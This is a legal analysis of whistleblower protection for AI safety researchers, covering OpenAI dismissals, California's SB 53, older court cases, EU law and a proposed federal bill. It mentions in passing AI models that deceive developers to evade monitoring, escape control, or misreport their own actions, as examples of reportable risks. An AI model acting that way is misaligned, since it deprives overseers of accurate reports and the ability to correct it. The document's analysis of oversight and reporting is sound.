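An employer that receives a complaint of discrimination has a legal duty to take it seriously, whoever the accused is. If opposing a launch shielded an executive from such complaints, her colleagues would lose their own protection from discrimination. But an accusation unrelated to the launch would also suit a company that needed a pretext, because it moves the argument away from the launch. The postal inspector who wanted Quackenbush removed went back three years to find a blow Quackenbush had struck over a joke. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI did something similar, but a tribunal would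 want to know who made the complaint, whether it came before or after her objections, and how the company had handled similar complaints against people who supported the launch.

The burden of proof could decide a case like this. If the law protected her objections and used the contributing-factor test, the interval of a few weeks would probably shift that burden to OpenAI. A well-documented discrimination complaint might well meet it, but she would be able to answer the complaint, and OpenAI would have to show it to a judge.

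### The dismissals of 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo) broke the story but could not establish what they had allegedly leaked. Silicon UK noted that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner belonged to the "superalignment" team, which worked on how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. He was also an ally of the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. On the public record, internal politics is therefore a third possible motive, along with the alleged leak and Aschenbrenner's own criticisms.

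In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner gave his version. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident he sent it to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. Mowshowitz introduced these details in *OpenAI #8*, a commentary published soon afterwards, with the caution that they were true "at least according to Leopold".

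If Aschenbrenner's account is right, his dismissal had two causes: he shared a document outside the company, and his memo to the board led OpenAI to dismiss him rather than impose a lesser penalty. Testing only whether the stated reason was genuine would not reveal the memo's role, but the contributing-factor test would account for it, provided that the law also protected what he wrote to the board.

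### Equity and silence

At about the same time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign his exit papers. They included a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Departing employees who did not sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay. Sayidali and colleagues put the value of Kokotajlo's equity at nearly $2 million.

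Vox published documents about these terms in May 2024. OpenAI then said that it would not enforce them (VentureBeat) and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but the law had offered him little help, and he could not have known in advance that press coverage would lead the company to change its position.

The terms also affect dismissals. Urban Walter was free to criticise the Post Office after his dismissal, but a researcher who would lose her savings by speaking out is not. She also has less bargaining power, because an employer is more careful about whom it dismisses when it fears publicity.

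### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Those still working at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signers wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

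The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to use or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let employees discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against those who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

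Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers accused the company of recklessness but offered few details. The complaint was fair, though people bound by confidentiality agreements cannot easily give details.

OpenAI had by then dropped the non-disparagement terms. It has since published its Raising Concerns Policy, and legislators in California and Washington have taken up the gap the letter described. The fourth commitment matters most to an employee who fears dismissal, and it has progressed the least. In October 2026 OpenAI held that staff may raise any concern but must still obey its rules on sensitive information. The company writes those rules, investigates suspected breaches and decides the penalty.

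### The cases compared

The table leaves out Izmailov because he is not publicly known to have dissented. "Not public" in the fifth column means that the company may have given written reasons, but nobody has reported them.

| Person | Act that a law might protect | Time to dismissal | Stated reason | Written reasons | Outside appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Security memo to the board | Months | Leaking information | Not public | None under at-will employment |
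| Safety executive, January 2026 | Objecting to the launch of "adult mode" | Weeks | Sexual discrimination, which she denies | Not public | None under at-will employment |
| Korbak, 2026 | Work with METR; public posts on safety | About a month after METR's report; weeks after the posts | Mishandling sensitive information | None, he says | None under at-will employment |
| Balesni, 2026 | Work on monitoring and with outside researchers; public posts | Weeks after the posts | Mishandling sensitive information | Not public; told in a call | None under at-will employment |
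| Wang, 2026 | Advocating "pacing"; public posts | Weeks after the posts | Mishandling sensitive information; she says an executive's email | Not public | None under at-will employment |

All five could still sue if their cases fell under an exception to at-will employment. In an appeal, by contrast, the employer would have to defend its decision whether or not it had broken a specific law.

In every case the company gave misconduct, not bad advice, as its reason and denied, or did not mention, any link to dissent. "Poor judgement" may therefore be a less likely pretext than the invented case of the dismissed researcher suggests. An employer that wants to remove a critic can look for a breach of the confidentiality rules instead, and safety staff who work with outside evaluators every day will have more chances than most employees to commit one.

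### What the public evidence cannot settle

The timing is suggestive, but safety staff raise concerns constantly as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of a safety researcher will come within weeks of an objection. Timing alone is therefore weaker evidence of retaliation in their case than it would be for a customs clerk who refused a political assessment once a year.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the number of cases whether dissenters are more likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs, because newspapers report on the people the company dismissed and not on those who objected and stayed. A fair count would also have to include the researchers whose concerns helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra.

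Better evidence of motive exists, but OpenAI holds most of it. The date the investigation began would help, because an investigation that began with the leak to The Information would look different from one that began after the September posts. Records of what happened to other employees who used disappearing messages with outsiders or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed would also help. The decision-makers' messages might show whether they had complained about the posts. A federal tribunal considers much the same things when an agency has to justify dismissing a whistleblower.

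If people at OpenAI believe that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, they will talk to METR less, even if the company had an excellent reason it has never disclosed. So far the main evidence for such a chilling effect is the word of the people who lost their jobs. Kokotajlo had also used the phrase "chilling effect" two years earlier, about pressure on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI (Fortune (2024)). OpenAI would reassure the remaining staff more by giving a dismissed employee specific reasons, and having someone outside the company test them, than by sending a memo saying that it never dismisses people for raising concerns.

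### Resignations

Many dissenters leave before anyone can dismiss them. In February 2026, the week news of the executive's dismissal came out, a researcher left OpenAI after two years over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to users being manipulated. In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned and warned about the direction of AI as a whole.

Removal protection does nothing for staff who resigned, since reinstatement would return them to work they had decided not to do. They need to keep the equity they have earned, to be free to criticise their former employer, and to be able to lawfully take confidential information to someone with authority.

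The line between the two groups is not always clear. A company can push a researcher to resign by taking away her projects or her access to unreleased models. American courts treat such a resignation as a dismissal only if the employer made conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt forced to leave, and being moved to dull work rarely qualifies. A rule that covered only formal dismissals would give employers a reason to force resignations instead. The Post Office used a cruder version of this method when it accepted a resignation that Walter had never offered.

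## California and European protections now in force

The researchers OpenAI dismissed had no right of appeal, but someone in their position may be able to sue. In California, she could use the state's general whistleblower law, a 2025 statute on advanced AI, or the court-made rule from *Tameny* against dismissals that violate public policy. These protect particular reports or refusals but don't require the employer to have a good reason for dismissing her.

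### Reporting a violation

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry. It prohibits employers from retaliating against employees for disclosing information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. Under the current wording, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), employees can report to a government agency, to anyone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, and those whom an employer dismisses because it thinks they may make a report.

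A memo to a manager is therefore enough, even if writing such memos is part of the employee's job. Under *Garcetti*, by contrast, the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their job duties. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report can count even when the person receiving it already knew of the violation. This helps safety staff because leadership has usually seen the test results before anyone objects to a release.

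But California's section protects a report only if it concerns something unlawful. LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that New York protects reports of serious danger to the public even when nobody has broken a law. California's section also excludes contractors, whom AI developers often use to test models.

Section 1102.5 also has an exception for employers who act against employees for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, which a safety report is likely to contain. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection covers only liability under trade secret law, so their employer could still fire them.

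### Proving retaliation

Wallen Lawson worked for a paint manufacturer, looking after its products in a chain of home improvement stores. By his account, his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the stores would have to sell it at a discount and the manufacturer would not have to buy it back. He refused and complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. The company stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of evaluating him. Lawson had also been missing his sales targets, and some months later the company dismissed him for poor performance.

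A federal judge ruled against Lawson because he could not show that his employer's stated reason for firing him was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), the Supreme Court of California held that whistleblowers do not need to show pretext. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code uses the contributing-factor test, and the employer must prove its defence by "clear and convincing" evidence, as under the federal whistleblower law.

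The court did not decide whether Lawson should win, and his employer could still rely on his sales figures. A safety researcher has no sales figures, so a company may struggle to meet that standard if its only evidence of her "poor judgement" is the opinion of managers she disagreed with.

*Senate Bill No. 497* amended section 98.6 of the Labor Code so that a court presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected conduct, including reports under section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption. The hypothetical researcher lost her job after three weeks, but the presumption would help her only if her advice had also reported a violation.

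An employee who wins a claim under Section 98.6 is entitled to reinstatement and lost wages. She must complain to the state's Labor Commissioner within a year, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

### California's rule about politics

Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code are the closest thing the state has to a Pendleton Act for private employers. They forbid employers to control their employees' political activities or to coerce them into following a political line. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's supreme court read "political activity" to include promoting a cause as well as supporting a candidate.

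An employee who campaigns publicly for slower AI development, as the three researchers dismissed in September 2026 had done, might therefore have a claim if her employer dismissed her for it. She would still have to show that the employer was enforcing a policy on political activity or trying to coerce its staff. The 90-day presumption also applies to these sections. But a memo arguing that one model is not ready is hard to describe as political activity, so a researcher could be better protected for her posts about AI in general than for her advice on the model she tested.

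### What SB 53 adds

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. It requires them to publish safety documents. It also added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code, which protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

California's law protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries after a model escapes control or someone steals its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

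Someone who tests models for such behaviour is clearly a covered employee, but the status of other staff is less clear. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since theft of the weights can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide, and until it does, an employee outside the safety team can't be sure she is covered before she speaks.

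A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. For a risk to be catastrophic, it must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm also has to come about in one of these ways:

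- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form.

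LawAI criticises the threshold as high and hard to calculate, and worries that it will discourage reporting. A danger to 49 people would not meet it, and hundreds of deaths that a model contributed to in separate incidents would not either, because the deaths must come from a single incident. A large cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out may also fall outside the definition. The objections to OpenAI's "adult mode" were about child safety and would almost certainly not have qualified.

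### Where a covered employee can report

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list does not include journalists, private safety organisations or the public, even in an emergency. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, who helped the mail clerks in 1912.

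Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The person who reports gets monthly updates on the investigation. At least every quarter, the company must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This could get a warning to the board even when a manager would prefer to stop it.

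Anonymity may not last, because only a few people may have known what the report describes, and SB 53 does not explicitly stop the company from trying to find out who wrote it. LawAI also noticed that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If the company identifies someone who was sincere but had too little evidence, she may have no claim under section 1107.1.

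### Injunctions and penalties

A dismissed covered employee can ask a court for a temporary injunction, which might keep her in her job while the case continues. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the developer violated the section, and the court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. Teresa Chambers waited more than six years for reinstatement, so temporary injunctions could be the most valuable part of the law for a researcher who wants to return while her objection still matters.

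An injunction does not stop a developer from dismissing an employee for conduct unrelated to her claim. If the company accuses her of mishandling confidential information, it will say that this reason is unrelated, and the judge will have to form a view on that before hearing all the evidence.

SB 53 applies the contributing-factor test to these claims, but it is unclear whether the 90-day presumption also applies. Section 98.6 refers to the Labor Code chapter that contains section 1102.5. Section 1107.1 is in a new chapter, and the version of section 98.6 on FindLaw in mid-2026 still did not mention that chapter. An employee could argue that section 98.6's general reference to "any rights afforded them" is enough for the presumption to apply.

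The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation. LawAI describes it as a government fine, but under *Senate Bill No. 497* the money goes to the employee. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation against one employee is 0.002% of that revenue. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, since a court can award damages and legal fees. The court can also order the company to hand over its internal messages.

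Many employers require staff to take disputes to private arbitration instead of open court. California tried to stop employers from making this a condition of employment, but a court has barred the Labor Commissioner from enforcing that ban against agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act. An arbitrator can still award damages, but the evidence is less likely to become public.

Little evidence is available yet on how section 1107.1 works in practice. The Department of Industrial Relations' list of retaliation laws does not include it. The attorney general's first annual report on disclosures by covered employees is not due before January 2027.

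### Breaking a published framework

SB 53 may help safety staff most through a separate requirement that large frontier developers publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the developer does not follow the framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

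This can turn an objection to a release into a report of illegality. Suppose a framework requires a Safeguards Report before release, and leadership approves a model without one. A researcher who points this out to her manager has reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking a state statute, so section 1102.5 protects her. It would also protect an engineer with no safety duties, and neither employee has to show that anyone could be hurt.

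The same applies to false statements. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announces that it completed all the tests its framework requires, a tester who knows that it dropped one can report that.

The developer writes its own framework, which weakens the protection. A vague framework is harder to break, so it gives employees less to report, and the company's lawyers will know this when they draft it. OpenAI's relies partly on "holistic judgment", and leaders who exercise that judgment badly have not obviously broken the framework. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

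### Which developers are covered

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or has started training one meant to exceed that number. Later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications count towards the total. In January 2026, LawAI named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The $500 million revenue test for large developers includes affiliated companies, so xAI probably meets it now that it is part of SpaceX.

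Anthropic's position is less clear. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But a single model above that threshold, even an unreleased one, is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and Kaplan's statement does not rule one out. Anthropic also published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests that it expects the law to apply.

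The statement matters more for individual models. Section 1107.1 protects warnings about a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size, but the duty to follow a published framework covers only "frontier models", those above the threshold. So if Anthropic released a smaller Claude model in breach of its framework, it could argue that it had not violated SB 53. A researcher who had objected would then need to show a catastrophic risk, or at least that she had reasonable cause to think the framework duty applied.

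More efficient training will widen this gap, because developers will be able to build more dangerous models without reaching 10^26 operations. The legislature seems to have foreseen this, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

### Two professionals who objected

An employee can also sue for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, a claim the California Supreme Court recognised in *Tameny*. Courts have had to decide whether this claim covers professionals who think a product is unsafe.

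Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. In 1975 she was the only physician on a team developing a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The medicine contained saccharin, which some researchers then suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Everyone except Pierce then decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently at the direction of the marketing division.

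She objected in a memo and told her supervisor that the work would violate her Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project. When they met to discuss other work, she understood him to say that she was inadequate in several ways and could not expect promotion. She resigned the next day and sued.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled against Pierce even though it assumed she had lost her job solely because of a dispute over saccharin. The court accepted that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy", and that a professional code of ethics can sometimes provide such a mandate. But Pierce had said that saccharin was controversial, not that it was harmful. The court considered this a difference of medical opinion, and feared chaos if any one doctor's conscience could stop a research project.

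Justice Pashman dissented, listing several codes of medical ethics that forbid doctors to expose patients to unnecessary risk. He thought Pierce should have had the chance to prove at trial that one of them applied. A safety researcher would have trouble making even that argument, since her profession has no licensing body and no generally accepted code.

The majority also reasoned that Pierce could not have harmed anyone by continuing her work, because Ortho needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration before it could test the drug on people. This reasoning is much less persuasive for AI, because a company's leadership can overrule a researcher and release the model the same day.

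Richard Green did better. He had inspected parts at Ralee Engineering, a Californian aircraft supplier, since 1968. He said that from 1990 he noticed the company shipping parts that had failed his team's inspections. He complained to supervisors, managers and the company's president, but to no one outside the company. In 1991 Ralee closed the night shift, citing a fall in orders. It dismissed Green but kept some less experienced inspectors from that shift.

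The Supreme Court of California, in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), allowed Green's lawsuit to proceed but did not award him damages. California requires the public policy behind such a claim to be "tethered to" a constitutional or statutory provision, and the court held that federal aviation safety regulations met this requirement because they carried out a statute.

Pierce was at least as qualified to judge her product as Green was to judge his. Green won because the parts had failed a test that he could connect to safety regulations, whereas Pierce had only her own assessment of a risk. AI safety staff are usually in Pierce's position, because no regulation sets out how honest or secure a model must be before release.

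Company policies do not normally fill that gap. The court in *Green* repeated an earlier ruling that employees cannot use this kind of claim to enforce an employer's internal policies. New Jersey's courts have taken a similar view of the state's whistleblower statute. O'Brien, Flynn and Janko describe a later case in which an employee handbook and a nursing code did not provide the standard the plaintiff needed. SB 53 changes this for AI frameworks by requiring large developers to comply with them. A researcher dismissed for reporting a breach can now point to a statute, as Green did, although no court is known to have ruled on such a claim.

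### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has extended that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

Staff need a legal duty to cite in a report, so the Act's other dates matter too. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties most relevant to safety staff have applied since August 2025. They require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth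 of California's threshold, so the Act probably covers many of the models that SB 53 misses.

The directive gives more protection than California law. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and also colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a report. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. An employee can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, so she could act before a release. She only has to show that she made a report and then suffered some detriment. The employer must then prove that it had justified grounds unrelated to the report.

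The directive also protects her for going public when the authorities have not acted appropriately on her report in time, or when she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. California has no comparable protection for going public. Under the directive, her employer generally cannot hold her liable for revealing a trade secret if she reasonably believed that she had to reveal it to expose the breach.

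The directive's protection depends on where a researcher works, because it operates through the employment laws of the member states. A researcher in Dublin or Paris can rely on it, but one in London or Zurich cannot, since the United Kingdom and Switzerland are outside the EU. A researcher in San Francisco could still send a report to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, but she would have little chance of enforcing European job protection against an American employer.

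European law does not protect simple disagreement either. An employee is protected only if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her information concerns a breach, and a developer can release a model against its own testers' advice without breaching the AI Act.

### One objection in four versions

The hypothetical researcher found that a model misreported its own actions. Suppose she is a covered employee in California, working for a large frontier developer, and the model is above the threshold. Whether she has a claim after her dismissal depends on what she wrote and where she sent it.

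| Her objection | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 | Wrongful discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would not release the model yet | No | No | No |
| The company skipped a test its framework requires | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The model could escape control and cause mass casualties | Only if she also reports a violation | Yes, with reasonable cause | Uncertain |
| She sends the same warning to an outside evaluator | No | No | Unlikely |

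A safety employee who only disagreed with a release decision would lose her case even if her manager had admitted in a message that he dismissed her for disagreeing. She would still lose if her advice was excellent and events proved her right within a week.

If she reported a breach of the framework, the dismissal three weeks later would trigger the 90-day presumption, and the company would need strong evidence of her "poor judgement". She would need to have raised the breach before the company dismissed her, or at least to have given it reason to think she would. If her lawyer found the missing test only afterwards, her original memo would still express only disagreement. Safety staff therefore have good reason to know their employer's framework well and to cite it when they object.

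To report a catastrophic risk, she would have to explain how a model that misreports its actions could escape control and harm more than 50 people in one incident. Her tests may reasonably support that conclusion, or it may go well beyond them. The law gives her an incentive to describe the worst case, because a more cautious report might not be protected. But if she exaggerates, she gives the company stronger evidence that her judgement is poor.

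Disclosure to an outside evaluator is the situation closest to the cases of Korbak and Balesni. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't protect employees who talk to them, even if the company arranged the contact. If an employee had already given her manager the same warning about catastrophic risk, the law would still protect that earlier report. The company could cite the disclosure to the evaluator as an independent reason for dismissing her, but it would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for that disclosure alone. Its treatment of colleagues who shared similar material with the same evaluator would be important evidence. If the company's framework promised evaluators access to information, she would be safer telling the attorney general that the company was withholding it from them.

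## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would apply in every state. It does not have the high threshold of harm that California's SB 53 sets for protecting warnings about danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 as S. 1792 with five colleagues from both parties, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460. Grassley also helped write the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. The AI bill uses much the same procedure, so the record of Sarbanes-Oxley is the best available evidence of how the bill would work.

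### Who could report, and what

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business engaged in commerce, regardless of how much computing power the developer uses or whether the person works on safety. Contractors who test models would qualify if the developer pays them, although California's general whistleblower law excludes them.

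A report has to concern one of the following:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The employee need only reasonably believe that the conduct she reports fits one of these descriptions. The security standard is the easiest to meet, because the lapse only has to be one that "could potentially" allow a theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defences against foreign spies would probably have met it.

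The bill would protect an employee who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. Inside the company, she could report to anyone who supervises her, or to a colleague she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the problem. The bill does not cover disclosures to journalists or private evaluators, so it would have given Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni little protection if OpenAI dismissed them for what they told outside safety organisations.

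### Would a memo against a release count?

A memo to a manager can count as a report under the bill, but many memos opposing a release would not. If the hypothetical researcher writes only that she would wait another month, she has not identified a violation or a danger.

Suppose she writes instead that the model can plan attacks on power grids and that its safeguards do not stop it. Her memo describes a specific danger, but the bill protects information about a failure to respond to a danger. Until the leadership decides, nobody has failed to respond, and her memo is part of the response. A court might read the bill broadly and protect her, or it might hold that she had reported a risk and not a failure. Her protection is therefore less certain before the decision, when her advice could still change it, than afterward. If the leadership approved the release with the same weak safeguards,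 a second memo objecting to that decision would fit the bill's wording much better.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) urge Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. They argue that the employee would otherwise have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, a double burden they find in no comparable statute. It is unclear what counts as an "appropriate" response, and an employer could point to a cosmetic one. A large AI developer could cite the safeguards reports, recommendations and written justifications for the remaining risk that its release process produces.

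Safety staff describe dangers every day, so without the wording, a large share of their routine test reports might become protected disclosures. Federal whistleblower law addresses the same problem without such wording by requiring the danger to be substantial and specific.

The bill has no exception for reports that employees make as part of their jobs. The Labor Department's review board rejected such an exception under Sarbanes-Oxley in *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010), and it would probably also reject one for a researcher whose job is to write risk assessments.

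### From complaint to remedy

A dismissed researcher would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill adopts the procedure of an aviation safety law from 2000, which Sarbanes-Oxley also uses. That procedure gives the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) 60 days to investigate, a deadline OSHA often misses. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and appeal to the review board. The contributing-factor test applies throughout.

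If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the researcher has not delayed it in bad faith, she could move the case out of the executive branch to a federal court and ask for a jury. An EPA scientist with an ordinary appeal has to wait for a board whose members the president can remove.

The bill allows years to file a lawsuit, up to ten in some circumstances, but an employee can sue only after complaining to the department, and the aviation law gives employees just 90 days to complain. Sarbanes-Oxley had the same limit until Congress doubled it in 2010. A researcher who waited a year, relying on the longer period, could lose her claim.

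If she wins, she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. OSHA could also order her temporary reinstatement once it found reasonable cause to believe her, and under the aviation procedure the company's objection would not suspend the order. However, a court might refuse to enforce the order, as a divided federal appeals court did with a similar one under Sarbanes-Oxley in *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006).

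No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not force her into arbitration first. California's attempt to restrict forced arbitration conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act, but Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes.

The bill would go well beyond forbidding certain motives for dismissal. It would give a dismissed researcher an investigator, a lighter burden of proof and a right to reinstatement. Under the Pendleton Act, a dismissed clerk depended on a prosecutor and had no right to his old job.

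The bill would not require a company to have a good reason for dismissing an employee, or to give her any reason at the time. The company would have to explain the dismissal only after she complained, when its lawyers could help choose the explanation. If she had never made a qualifying report, the company could openly dismiss her for disagreeing with a release.

### Amendments proposed in 2026

Gitau and colleagues wrote their proposals for two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. They want Congress to pass the bill, but they found several groups of people and kinds of report that it would not cover.

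Some outside evaluators work with a developer under an unpaid partnership, so the bill would not protect them from retaliation by that developer. One proposed amendment would cover anyone a developer gives access, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or safety information about one. Another would protect reports of violations of state AI laws. For example, a researcher who reported that her employer had skipped a test required by its published framework would be reporting a breach of California's SB 53, not of federal law. A third amendment would protect employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal, as California law already does.

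The proposed amendments would expressly count equity as part of back pay. Employees of AI developers receive much of their pay in equity, and it is unclear whether "back pay" includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57% is equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and a court counts only salary, doubling the back pay would only replace what she lost. The amendments would also let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that is $50 million, compared with a maximum of $10,000 under California's penalty.

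Gitau and colleagues also propose prison terms for managers who deliberately retaliate, up to one year in ordinary cases and up to five in serious ones. The Pendleton Act also had criminal penalties, but they did little to protect the clerk. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and value the penalties mainly as a deterrent, because a manager cannot pass a prison sentence on to the company.

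Another amendment would copy California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. Safety staff may make a qualifying report every month, in which case the presumption would almost never lapse and the company would have to justify nearly any dismissal. That would be close to a just-cause rule for the people who report most often, and it would give underperforming employees a reason to keep reporting. The amendment may change little in practice, because the contributing-factor test already gives weight to timing.

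Many researchers at AI developers hold visas that depend on their employer, so losing their job can mean leaving the country. The bill does not address this. Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation and allow the person to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continues. They would also let a judge keep an employee in her job during the case, and would forbid confidentiality agreements that discourage reports, even if the company never enforces them. The securities regulator already has a similar rule on confidentiality agreements.

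### Trade secrets and disgruntled employees

The most contentious amendment would protect some disclosures to the public. An employee could go to the press if the proper channels failed to act within a reasonable time, or if she reasonably believed either that the danger was imminent and serious or that using those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The amendment would not protect disclosures of classified information. The European directive has a similar provision, but the proposal concedes that allowing employees to go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

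The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) assessed the original bill more favourably. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) found that it met almost all of their criteria for such a law. They gave the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model could be used for cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The federal bill could protect an employee who reported the company's inadequate safeguards to an agency, even though the damage would be far below the threshold that California later adopted.

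Bullock and Arnold also described the companies' concern that a law that was too broad might let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor and call it whistleblowing. They thought the bill avoided this by protecting only reports to officials and people inside the company. They acknowledged the drawback that it would probably not protect warnings about highly speculative harms, or anything an employee told the media or a watchdog group.

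Protecting speculative warnings inside the company would put no trade secrets at risk, because the people receiving them already have access to the information.

Employers would also have some defence against misuse. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, and under the aviation procedure the Labor Department can order an employee who complains in bad faith to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. That sum would do little to deter a well-paid engineer, but the cost of hiring her own lawyer might deter her.

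### Stalled in Congress

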